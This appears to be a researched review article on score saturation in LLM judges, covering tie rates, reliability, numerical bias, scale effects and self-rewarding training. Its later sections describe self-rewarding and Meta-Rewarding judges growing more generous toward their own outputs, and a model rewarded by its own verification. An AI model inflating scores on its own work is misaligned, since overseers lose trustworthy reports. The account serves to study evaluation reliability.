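# Score saturation in LLM judges: how to detect that an automated grader has stopped discriminating, and whether added diversity restores it

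## What does it mean for an LLM judge to stop discriminating?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares model outputs. It reads a task and one or more answers, often with a list of criteria called a rubric, and returns a number or names a winner. Developers turned to LLM judges because human graders are expensive and older automatic metrics mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM judging as the de facto standard for open-ended tasks, such as essays or advice, which have no answer key.

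People use LLM judges mainly for evaluation and training. As an evaluator, a judge helps people decide which model is better or which of several answers to show a user. In training, it supplies the reward from which another model, called the policy, learns. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on medical and science questions, using a judge that scored each answer against a rubric. When they changed only the judge, trying five in all, the trained policy's scores varied substantially.

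Both uses depend on differences between scores. If a judge gives nearly every answer the same mark, an evaluator cannot use it to rank models, and a policy gets no indication of which answers to produce more often. *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in choosing a summarization model for production at the software company ServiceNow. An LLM judge rated contract summaries written by eight models. The models' average scores for hallucination, meaning invented content, all rounded to a perfect 1.00 and lay within 0.00225 of each other. The paper notes that "compressed scores do not imply identical model quality".

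### How judges score, and how policies learn from the scores

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores each answer alone, on an absolute scale. The judge prompt in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) is typical. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on up to five. In comparative scoring, the judge compares two answers (pairwise) or a whole set (groupwise). A pairwise judge names a winner or declares a tie. A groupwise judge ranks the set or scores its members against each other, and those scores have no meaning outside the set. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng et al., 2026), which presents a groupwise judge for machine translation, warns that the best answer in a poor group may get a high score and still be poor.

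Three training methods come up throughout the literature on saturated judges. The first, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a policy on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. When the pairs come from an LLM judge, its scores determine which answer is chosen and which is rejected.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the policy write a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's mean. Training makes answers above the mean more probable and answers below it less probable, based on how far each score is from the mean. If all the answers get the same score, every difference is zero and the group, called a dead group, contributes nothing to training.

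In self-rewarding training, one model writes answers, scores them and learns from those scores. Yuan and colleagues had their model write four answers to each new prompt and score each answer three times, then trained it with DPO on the answers with the highest and lowest average scores. The improved model started the next round. A later variant, Meta-Rewarding, also trains the model's judging, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains.

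These training methods depend on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, not on the absolute level of the scores. If a judge added half a point to every answer's score, the DPO pairs and the normalized GRPO rewards would stay the same, as long as no score hit the top of the scale. When the scores are equal, they give the model nothing to learn from, and Yuan and colleagues discarded any pair whose two answers had equal scores.

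### Discrimination, saturation and ties

Discrimination is a judge's ability to give different scores to answers that differ in quality, and to give the better answers higher scores. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists these as two separate requirements for a GRPO reward.

When answers are either right or wrong, researchers can measure discrimination directly. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The more capable judges reached 0.907 to 0.934 on hard science questions and competition mathematics. These judges separated right answers from wrong ones well, but the result doesn't show whether they could tell which of two correct answers is clearer.

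Score saturation means that scores bunch at or near one value, usually the maximum, even though the answers differ in quality. Ten perfect scores for ten flawless answers are therefore not saturation. The saturation rate is the share of answers that receive the maximum allowed score. When Yang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score translations pointwise, the rate ranged from 28% to 64% across seven test sets. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, recorded a rate of 95.5% for a judge in a training run. The rate depends on the whole set-up, not only on the model. *Same Judgement, Different Scores*, which used an unusual scale from 0.74 to 1.48, found that judges gave the maximum score to 14.3% of answers when evaluating in Chinese and 38.7% in Japanese.

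The tie rate is the share of pairs of answers to the same prompt that receive equal scores. It detects bunching below the maximum score, which the saturation rate does not. For example, a judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10 has a saturation rate of zero and a tie rate of 100%.

The table below shows invented scores from two judges for the same ten answers, on a scale of 1 to 10. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far scores lie from their mean.

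| Answer, from best to worst | Discriminating judge | Saturated judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| **Mean** | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| **SD** | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| **Tie rate** | 2% (1 of 45 pairs) | 64% (29 of 45 pairs) |
| **Saturation rate** | 10% | 80% |

Ten answers make 45 pairs. The saturated judge gives the two answers different scores in only 16 of those pairs, and it gets five of the 16 wrong because it marked down the fourth-best answer. If a coin toss settles the ties, this judge picks the better answer in about 57% of pairs, compared with 99% for the discriminating judge and 50% for guessing.

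### Three situations that look alike in a log of scores

An engineer who finds a column of tens in a training log can't tell from the scores alone why they are equal. There are at least three possible reasons.

In the strict sense, a judge is saturated only when answers differ in quality but their scores do not. Proving this requires an anchor, meaning a check outside the judge, such as exact answers or human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) uses a good anchor called TEDS, a fixed formula that measures from 0 to 1 how closely HTML code matches the correct table. A model converted pictures of tables into HTML and revised each result seven times, and the same model, acting as judge, scored every version out of 100. Among pairs of versions that were not identical, 37.5% or 49.1% got equal scores, depending on the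 data set. Some of the differences were trivial, but even among pairs at least 0.05 apart on TEDS, the judge gave equal scores to between 23.6% and 42.2%. Some of those gaps may not matter to a reader, because TEDS also penalizes departures from the annotators' formatting conventions.

Human preferences can also serve as a reference for checking whether a judge discriminates. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compares judges' scores for chosen and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts. Some of the steadiest judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored the chosen answer strictly higher in only 50.1% of cases, and a smaller judge did so in 16.9%.

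An LLM judge can often tell two answers apart even when it gives them the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score several answers to each of 5,000 user prompts. The judge used only about 20 different values on a 0–100 scale and tied 66.5% of pairs, while the reference labels tied only 16.1%. Landesberg also asked the same model to compare answers directly. On pairs that the judge had tied but the reference labels had not, it picked one answer 97.9% of the time, and its choices were 78.5% accurate. Much of the missing discrimination therefore came from how the judge reported its scores.

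Pairwise judges also produce ties. In a test on search results, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports tie rates from about 24% to over 45%, counting a verdict as a tie if it flipped when the two passages swapped places. Ties were more common when the passages were closer in relevance. How much scores bunch together also depends on the judge. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that, on the same candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems, two judges from the GPT-OSS family used much of the range from 1 to 10, while two Qwen3 judges put most scores near 10.

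The second possibility is that the answers have become equally good, so equal scores are correct. A policy may produce near-copies of one answer, or different answers of the same quality. In Kim's experiment, 54% of the revision steps left the table unchanged. When Yang and colleagues picked translations at random to test judges, human raters had often given all of them similar scores near the ceiling. To make the test meaningful, the researchers kept only groups that included the translations with the lowest and the highest human scores.

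Evidence for this second possibility is easy to misread. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much scores vary when one model answers the same question repeatedly. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, the variance was 0.266 for a small Qwen model and 0.000 for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They conclude that stronger models produce more deterministic outputs. That may be right, but the variance was calculated from the scores of five LLM judges, so it would also be zero if all five missed the same differences.

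Finally, the task may be so easy that every competent answer reaches the top score, in which case a harder task would separate the same models. In *SimGuide* (2026), which compares ways of telling a planning agent about its user's preferences, the benchmark resolved all five planned comparisons when the agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, three on GPT-4o and only two on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where perfect scores had become common. Researchers call this benchmark saturation. It is a property of the tasks, whereas score saturation concerns the judge. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the best models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest performance observed on it. If they are indistinguishable but not close to that level, the term is stagnation. By the same logic, identical scores below the top of the scale, such as a column of sixes, are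 poor evidence that a task is too easy.

The distinction matters because each problem needs a different fix. If the tasks are too easy, a replacement judge will also give every answer a ten. Harder tasks may not change the scores either if the judge can't detect differences in quality. An engineer can narrow down the cause with a probe, a test item with a known quality difference. If the judge's score changes on the probe, the judge can detect at least that kind of difference, and the problem is more likely to lie in the answers or the tasks.

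### Signal and noise in the spread of scores

It would be convenient if a wide spread of scores proved that a judge discriminates. It does not, because the same judge can give the same answer different scores on different occasions. The spread in a log therefore has two sources. Between-answer variance is how much scores differ across answers to the same prompt once repeated scoring has averaged out the chance variation. Repeat-scoring noise is how much they differ when the judge scores one answer again. If the noise is independent of the answers and the judge scores each answer once, the two add up:

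observed variance = between-answer variance + repeat-scoring noise

reliability = between-answer variance / observed variance

Two judges that score from 0 to 1 can have the same observed variance, 0.10, but very different reliability. Judge A has a between-answer standard deviation (SD) of 0.1 and a noise SD of 0.3. Squaring these gives a variance of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, so its reliability is 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1. Judge B has a between-answer SD of 0.3 and a noise SD of 0.1, so its reliability is 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9. A chart of total spread would show no difference between them. If the noise follows a bell curve and two answers lie one between-answer SD apart, judge A will put them in the order of its long-run average scores about 59% of the time, and judge B about 98%.

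Averaging repeated scores can make them less spread out but more informative. If judge A scores each answer nine times, the noise variance of the average score falls from 0.09 to 0.01. This reduces the observed variance from 0.10 to 0.02 and raises reliability from 0.1 to 0.5.

Noise of this size is realistic. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models scored pairs of answers to 29 questions, each answer 50 times. Noise made up 44.7% of the variance in scores. Reliability, measured by a closely related coefficient, was 0.58 for one judge and 0.77 for the other. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) cites 0.7 as the conventional threshold for acceptable reliability. The noise SD was about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, larger than the average gap between the two competing answers, which was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for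 the other.

Those figures probably overstate how reliable the judges are for training. Yagubyan's 55.3% of non-noise variance lies between questions, and a judge may well give higher scores to answers on some questions than on others. Landesberg found that 74% of the variance in the GPT-5 judge's scores lay between prompts and only 26% between answers to the same prompt. GRPO and DPO compare answers to the same prompt, so reliability has to be calculated among those answers.

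The reliability formula is also undefined for a judge that gives every answer the maximum score of 10. Such a judge has no repeat-scoring noise, but its observed variance is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Low noise alone therefore doesn't show that a judge can tell answers apart.

High reliability also does not guarantee the right order. A judge that scored answers purely by length would be very reliable. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges grade Brazilian exam essays several times. One or two scorings per essay were enough for a reliability of 0.80, but the judges' correlations with human scores stayed between 0.47 and 0.56. Repeating the grading further makes such scores steadier but not more accurate. A new metric that spreads models out may also rank them wrongly. Fahimi and colleagues replaced overall impressions with counts of the facts, questions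 and details that a summary preserved, and the eight models that had been almost level on hallucination now lay 0.32 to 0.48 apart. They did not test the new ranking against human preferences, so the wider spread does not yet show which summaries are better.

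## Why do judges give so many answers the same score?

Many judges bunch their scores before anyone trains a model on them. Part of the bunching comes from how a program extracts the score from the judge model, and part from the judge model itself, the prompt and the scale.

### Reading out a single number

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program running the model then picks one. Suppose a judge is about to write a score from 1 to 5. For one answer it might put 95% on "5" and 5% on "4". For another it might put 55% on "5", 35% on "4" and 10% on "3". The recorded score will usually be 5 for both, although the probability-weighted averages are 4.95 and 4.45.

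Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, gave an early description of the problem. On some tasks one digit dominated the scores, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. The models also tended to return whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties. The researchers replaced the single number with the weighted average:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 scores for each text. On a set of news summaries with human ratings, weighting scores by their probabilities raised the average rank correlation with humans from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. On Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, GPT-4's whole-number scores did better than its weighted ones, at 0.446 against 0.418. Liu, Iter and colleagues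 attribute this to ties among the whole-number scores, which they say inflate tau without reflecting better judgment. A poorly chosen metric can therefore favour a judge that gives more tied scores.

Running the judge again does not always recover the lost information. In one test from *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored a creative-writing task 100 times at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model pick the most probable token. The average score was 5.00, although the digit 4 had a probability of about 7%.

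### Favourite numbers

Weighting scores by their probability helps less if the probabilities are biased towards one number regardless of the answer being graded. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured this bias by asking five open models for a random integer within the scoring range. An unbiased model would give every integer the same probability, but these models favoured some numbers over others, and which numbers they favoured depended on the model, the task and the range.

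The researchers then lowered the probability of the numbers each judge favoured when it scored real texts. The average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.344 to 0.380 for summaries and from 0.619 to 0.715 for sentence similarity. One Llama judge, which went from 0.07 to 0.47, accounted for most of the gain in sentence similarity. For the helpfulness of chatbot answers, the task closest to a training judge's work, the correlation barely changed, from 0.130 to 0.138. The scores were already probability-weighted, so weighting had not removed the bias towards certain numbers.

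Part of the cause seems to be the training that teaches a raw language model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after this training. Each model rated every translation ten times on a scale from 0 to 9, and the study averaged the ratings. The scores varied before the training but clustered around 8 afterwards. Their distribution was then similar for most language pairs, even though the human scores differed from pair to pair. The clustering was weaker for translations from Nepali and Sinhala, which are probably rarer in the training data.

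Scores that clustered more tightly agreed less with human ratings, with a correlation of −0.60 between agreement and kurtosis, a measure of how sharply scores peak. Going back to the raw models would still be a mistake, because the trained versions agreed better with humans in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and language pair. All four exceptions involved Gemma, whose scores peaked most sharply. Sato and colleagues suggest that the raw models' scores varied because those models followed instructions poorly and answered partly at random.

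### Scoring an answer with nothing beside it

A pointwise judge sees one answer at a time, so it has to decide what each score means without other answers for comparison. Suppose two answers explain how to treat a burn. Both are clear and recommend cool water, but only one explains when to see a doctor. A judge that sees only the answer without this advice may find nothing wrong and give it a 10. The omission is much easier to notice when the two answers are side by side. This fits Landesberg's result that GPT-5 could usually pick the better of two answers it had scored equally.

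This affects some tasks more than others. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score the same 150 items. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical. When items were scored from 0 to 5, the judges' average scores agreed closely with the students' on the similarity of two sentences (0.905) and on toxicity (0.862). Agreement was much lower for summaries (0.582) and for open-ended chatbot answers (0.517), which Li and colleagues consider hard to score from a single response without more context or a reference.

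That explanation is incomplete, because the students could tell the answers apart. On the chatbot answers, the students' average score had a reliability of 0.899, compared with 0.632 for the judges' average. The student panel was twice as large, but doubling the panel of judges would raise its reliability only to about 0.77. One possible reason for the rest of the gap is that each student scored all 150 items and could carry a standard from one to the next, whereas an LLM judge normally has no memory of earlier calls. The experiment did not test this.

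### Lenient judges

Leniency varies a great deal between models, even on identical answers. The research-mathematics experiment in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* shows this well because the researchers knew which solutions were correct. They collected 192 expert-written problems and, for each original problem, assembled nine model-written solutions, four correct and five wrong, checking the reasoning by hand. A judge saw one solution at a time, wrote an analysis and gave a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The researchers repeated this 64 times per solution and averaged the scores.

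The GPT-OSS judges spread their scores far more widely than the Qwen3 judges, but this affected the rankings less than one might expect. In the table, AUC is the AUROC calculated among solutions to the same problem, with ties counting half.

| Judge | Scores | AUC | Top-ranked solution is correct | Correct solutions found in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Spread out | 0.714 | 67.2% | 76.9% |
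| GPT-OSS-20B | Spread out | 0.690 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Near 10 | 0.695 | 62.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Near 10 | 0.658 | 61.3% | 72.4% |

The larger Qwen3 judge had the strongest ceiling effect, yet it had a slightly higher AUC than the smaller GPT-OSS judge and put more correct solutions in the top five than any other judge. It was weak at choosing a single winner, which is the ability that matters if a system shows a user only the best answer.

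Averaging 64 scores probably helped the Qwen3 judges. A wrong solution might get a 10 in 50 runs and a 9 in the other 14, while a correct one gets a 10 in 62 runs and a 9 in two. Their averages, 9.78 and 9.97, would rank them correctly. If the judge scored each solution only once, the two would tie about 76% of the time. A training run that scores every answer once would lose most of this information.

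In the experiment, both Qwen3 judges scored 53% of wrong solutions above the average for the same problem. That figure looks worse than it is because, when most scores lie near 10, a few low ones pull the average down and leave nearly everything else above it. The larger Qwen3 judge also scored 90% of the correct model-written solutions above the average, so it still separated correct solutions from wrong ones to some extent.

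The scoring instructions partly explain why a judge may score too generously. They reserve a 10 for a complete and rigorous solution and lower the score for gaps and errors, so a judge that overlooks a solution's flaws would give it a 10. The researchers examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had scored above average as a judge but that their own method had ranked low. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need to check the argument, and 69% contained incorrect reasoning (many had both faults). The solutions often outlined a polished argument. A judge can miss such errors even if it spreads its scores out.

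Changing the prompt made little difference to the GPT-OSS judges' rankings. Their rankings under a 0–7 proof-grading prompt and a correct-or-incorrect prompt correlated at 0.91 or higher with each other and with the original ranking. The researchers did not repeat this test with the Qwen3 judges, so we don't know whether another prompt would have spread out those judges' scores.

Scores do not always bunch at the top. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided both ends of the scale. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), a GPT model spread its marks fairly evenly, while Gemini gave many marks near zero, many near the maximum and few in between. One judge in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) favoured a score of 4. In that paper, reordering the rubric or relabelling the scores left the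 overall distributions largely unchanged for every judge except a small Qwen model. This suggests that the tendency to favour particular scores comes mostly from the judge.

### The numbers on the scale

It would be natural to assume that 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 and 80 out of 100 mean the same thing to a judge. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested this on 13 scales. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions and then scored its own answers on each scale. The answers, the criteria and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. To compare the results, the researchers converted every score to a range of 0 to 100:

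normalized score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding user requests, the average score was 97.4 on the 0–5 scale, 93.3 on both 0–10 and 0–100, and 88.3 on a scale from 0.3 to 0.7. On competition mathematics, the average fell from 70.7 on 0–5 to 65.7 on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. A few unusual scales raised scores instead, including one from −5 to 2 that added 2.5 points on hard science questions.

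Individual scores changed more than the averages did. Across the 12 alternatives to the 0–5 scale, 14.2% of scores differed from their 0–5 counterpart by more than 10 normalized points, and 5.7% by more than 20. Rounding may explain part of this, because whole numbers on a 0–5 scale are 20 normalized points apart. With two more writing and chat benchmarks added, the share of scores that changed by more than 10 points averaged 19.9% on tasks that call for judgment and 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers.

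Wider ranges made scores somewhat more stable. For ranges starting at 0.74, the share of scores more than 10 points away from their value on the 0–100 scale fell from 16.0% with a maximum of 1.48 to 9.6% with a maximum of 15.74. The position of the maximum could matter much more:

| Range | Most common score | Share of answers receiving it | Its normalized value | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
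|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 4.0 | 77.0% | 100 | 15.9% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 | 12.1% |

On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge repeatedly gave the round number 7.0, which is only 80% of the way up. A non-round maximum does no harm in itself. On the scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the judge often gave either the maximum or 2.0, which is close enough to make little difference.

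Of the paper's 17 judges, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 discriminated worst, with an AUROC of 0.696. It was also the most sensitive to the scale. Between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales, 99.1% of its scores changed by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.4, which discriminated best. But judges that are sensitive to the scale do not always discriminate poorly. The smallest Gemma 3 judge had a respectable AUROC of 0.875, yet 88.0% of its scores changed by more than 10 points.

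Rankings of whole models were more robust. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, eight models kept the same order on all six scales, even where the average score fell by almost 10 points. This was a fairly easy test, because the models' average scores in mathematics ranged from 52 to 98. Two similar answers to one prompt would be much harder to rank consistently.

### Do more points on the scale help?

Giving a judge more scale points does not reliably make it discriminate better, because it may not use them. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate summaries from 1 to 100. The models gave scores such as 90 and 95 far more often than 92, and almost never gave scores from 1 to 60. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge also left most of its scale unused, so the problem is not limited to those older models.

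Kim and colleagues report one AUROC per judge, not one per scale, so their results cannot settle the question. Li and colleagues come closer by measuring how well judges agree with people on each scale. Overall agreement was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10, so the finer scales did not do better overall. But the differences are modest, and the order changed with the task. For open-ended chatbot answers, 0–10 came first. The experiment also allowed fractions on every scale, so it tested the range of the numbers more than how many values were available.

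Sato and colleagues found that changing the score range could reduce clustering and sometimes improve agreement with humans, but they had no general rule for choosing a range. Finding the best one requires testing the judge on the task it will grade.

Kim and colleagues also tried listing every permitted score in the prompt, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2, and, separately, telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. On a set of mathematics problems scored from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of scores that differed from those on the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 25.4% with the list and to 3.2% with the instruction. On Arena-Hard, it fell only from 97.1% to 93.7% and 71.6%, respectively.

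These changes make scores on different scales more comparable, but they don't necessarily make the judge better at distinguishing between answers. In the mathematics test, 95.4% of answers received the maximum score under the second prompt, compared with 72.4% under the list. On coding problems, the share rose from 11.4% to 65.7%. The second prompt made the scales agree more partly by giving more answers the top score. Many of those answers may have deserved it, but this kind of agreement does not cure saturation.

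### Several criteria, one impression

A detailed rubric should help separate answers, because one may be more accurate and another more concise, but only if the judge scores each criterion separately. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues examined this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), using Arena-Hard Auto, the automated benchmark built on the Arena-Hard requests. Four judges compared each model's answer with a baseline model's and gave verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then an overall verdict. The researchers converted all six verdicts to a scale of 1 to 5.

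In one group of models, the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four judges, exceeded 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings. If *k* criteria all correlate at *r*, their average carries about as much independent information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) separate criteria. Five criteria that correlate at 0.93 therefore carry about as much information as 5 / 4.72, or 1.06, separate criteria.

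The judges may not be the only cause of the correlations. The models ranged from one with 125 million parameters to versions of GPT-4, and a much stronger model could well be better on nearly every criterion. Even so, such close agreement is surprising when the criteria include both completeness and conciseness, which often conflict.

Feuer and colleagues also checked whether each judge's overall verdicts followed from its verdicts on the five criteria. They fitted a formula that predicts the former from the latter, first as a weighted sum and then with squares and interactions added. The share of variation in overall verdicts that the formula failed to predict (the unexplained variance) was 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 70.8% when the judge reasoned before its verdict and between 87.4% and 90.5% when it did not.

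This second figure reveals a different fault from the first. If a judge scored all six criteria from one general impression, the criteria would correlate almost perfectly and the unexplained variance would be close to zero. High unexplained variance means that something other than the stated criteria, possibly noise, drives the overall verdict. The DeepSeek figure may be distorted, because the software failed to extract between 13% and 17% of that judge's verdicts in the two groups of models concerned and recorded them as "no preference", which added ties that the judge never declared.

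The judges in this experiment always saw two answers together, so comparing answers is not enough to make judges keep the criteria separate. Asking about one criterion at a time changed the scores considerably but left the ranking of the models largely the same.

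## How does self-rewarding training push scores together?

When a model trains on its own judgments, every round changes both the judge and the answers. Scores can therefore bunch together because the judge becomes more generous or because the answers become more alike. Both can happen in the same run, and they look identical in a log. To separate them, researchers can have each round's judge score a fixed set of old answers, or have one fixed outside judge score each round's new answers.

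### The original loop

Yuan and colleagues published the self-rewarding loop in January 2024 and ran it on Meta's Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round, the model answered several thousand new prompts, gave each answer three scores out of 5, and learned through direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer its best answers to its worst.

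Scores were bunched together even before the training loop began. To make the grading examples, the researchers had a model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept the cases where the two orders agreed. So many of these examples had a score of 4 that the researchers discarded some to make the set less skewed. Averaging three scores adds a little resolution, but a judge that gives only 4s and 5s can still produce just four averages: 4, 4.33, 4.67 and 5.

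The first results showed little sign of trouble. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 user requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate rose from 9.94% after the initial fine-tuning to 15.38% after one round of DPO and 20.44% after two. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs of human-written answers also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%. But even in the final round, only 43.2% of the answers it gave a perfect 5 were the ones people had ranked first.

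These judging tests used answers written by people, but in the loop the judge must tell apart the model's own answers, which are probably more alike. Yuan and colleagues ran only three iterations, counting the initial fine-tuning, and expected the improvement to level off in realistic settings.

### The judge becomes more generous

Six months later, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that gains level off because the loop trains the model to answer but not to judge. They added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own judgments and picks the better one.

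The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the earlier grading examples, then ran four rounds of training with 5,000 prompts each. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer 11 times. The researchers used the average scores to choose DPO pairs for training the model to answer, preferring shorter answers when scores were close. To train the model to judge, they chose the answer whose 11 scores varied most, reasoning that the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge compared the judgments of that answer in pairs, in both orders, and a rating formula like those used in chess turned the results into a ranking. The best and worst judgments became a DPO pair.

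Both judgments in such a pair concern the same answer. Suppose the judge scored an answer 4 seven times and 5 four times. If the meta-judge prefers a judgment that ends in a 5, DPO makes the judge more likely to write similar judgments, including the score of 5. This does no harm if the meta-judge prefers high scores only when the answer deserves them.

When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the one with the higher score in 63.04% of cases in the first round and 97.68% in the second. When the scores were equal, the share of cases in which it chose the first judgment rose from 47.79% to 87.75%. By the second round, most of its choices were therefore predictable from the scores and the order of the judgments. Wu and colleagues trained the judging only in these two rounds and trained only the answering in the last two.

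The researchers had the judge from different training rounds score the same set of answers, all written by the original Llama model. After two rounds, the average score had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. Better answers cannot explain the rise, because the answers had not changed.

A higher average also leaves scores less room to vary. If scores lie between 0 and 5 and have a mean of *m*, their variance cannot exceed *m* × (5 − *m*). The largest possible standard deviation is therefore 1.92 at a mean of 4.1 and 1.19 at a mean of 4.7. Real scores usually vary much less than this limit allows, so the calculation shows only that the maximum possible spread fell.

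Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's tendency to give higher scores "accelerated score saturation" and made it worse at discriminating. Yet the policy kept improving, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.92% for the original Llama model to 39.44% after four rounds. An ordinary self-rewarding run with the same kind of length control reached 35.49%. The last two rounds added almost seven points, although the scores used to choose their training pairs had already shifted towards the top of the scale.

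One possible reason is that the judge started using finer scores. The instructions called for whole numbers, but after two rounds the judge often gave 4.5, 4.75 or 4.9. A judge that distinguishes 4.75 from 4.9 can still rank two good answers, even if both scores are nearly perfect. The average score alone therefore doesn't show how much discrimination the judge lost.

Tie rates would help, and although the paper does not report them, its figures allow a calculation. Wu and colleagues compared each judge with GPT-4 on about 170 pairs of answers from the original Llama model. They give the agreement twice, once counting each tie as half a success (*a*) and once leaving ties out (*b*). If *t* is the share of ties, then

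a = (1 − t) × b + t × 0.5

and therefore

t = (b − a) / (b − 0.5)

After the first round, *a* was 56.54% and *b* was 57.23%, so the tie share was 0.69 / 7.23, or about 10%. The table uses the same formula for the later rounds and the ordinary self-rewarding run. The tie shares come from this calculation, not from published figures for ties.

| Round | Ties, Meta-Rewarding | Agreement without ties | Ties, ordinary self-rewarding | Agreement without ties |
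|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 57.2% | 18% | 58.0% |
| 2 | 23% | 56.6% | 22% | 53.4% |
| 3 | 23% | 61.2% | 4% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 22% | 59.5% | 5% | 53.1% |

Ties more than doubled after the first round of Meta-Rewarding and stayed at that level. That share is high for scores averaged over 11 judgments, since two answers tie only if their averages match. The rise looks smaller when compared with the model both runs started from, for which the formula gives about 17% ties.

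The ordinary run, by contrast, ended with few ties, but its judge agreed with GPT-4 on only 53.1% of the remaining pairs, barely better than guessing. The Meta-Rewarding judge tied more often but agreed with GPT-4 more often when it did choose. With so few pairs, differences of a few points in agreement could be chance, but the figures don't support the idea that fewer ties mean a better judge.

The judge also tied more often on model-written answers, which are closer to what it grades in training, than on human-written ones. On human-written answers, the same formula gives roughly 35% ties after the first round of Meta-Rewarding and between 9% and 13% in later rounds, so the judge could still use different scores.

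### A judge can change without any judge training

Meta-Rewarding trained its judge directly, but an ordinary self-rewarding loop can also change how the model judges, because the judge and the policy are the same network and training the policy changes the weights they share. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) tested this with models that both create and interpret images. Each model's reward depended on how strongly that same model would answer "Yes" when asked whether an image matched its prompt.

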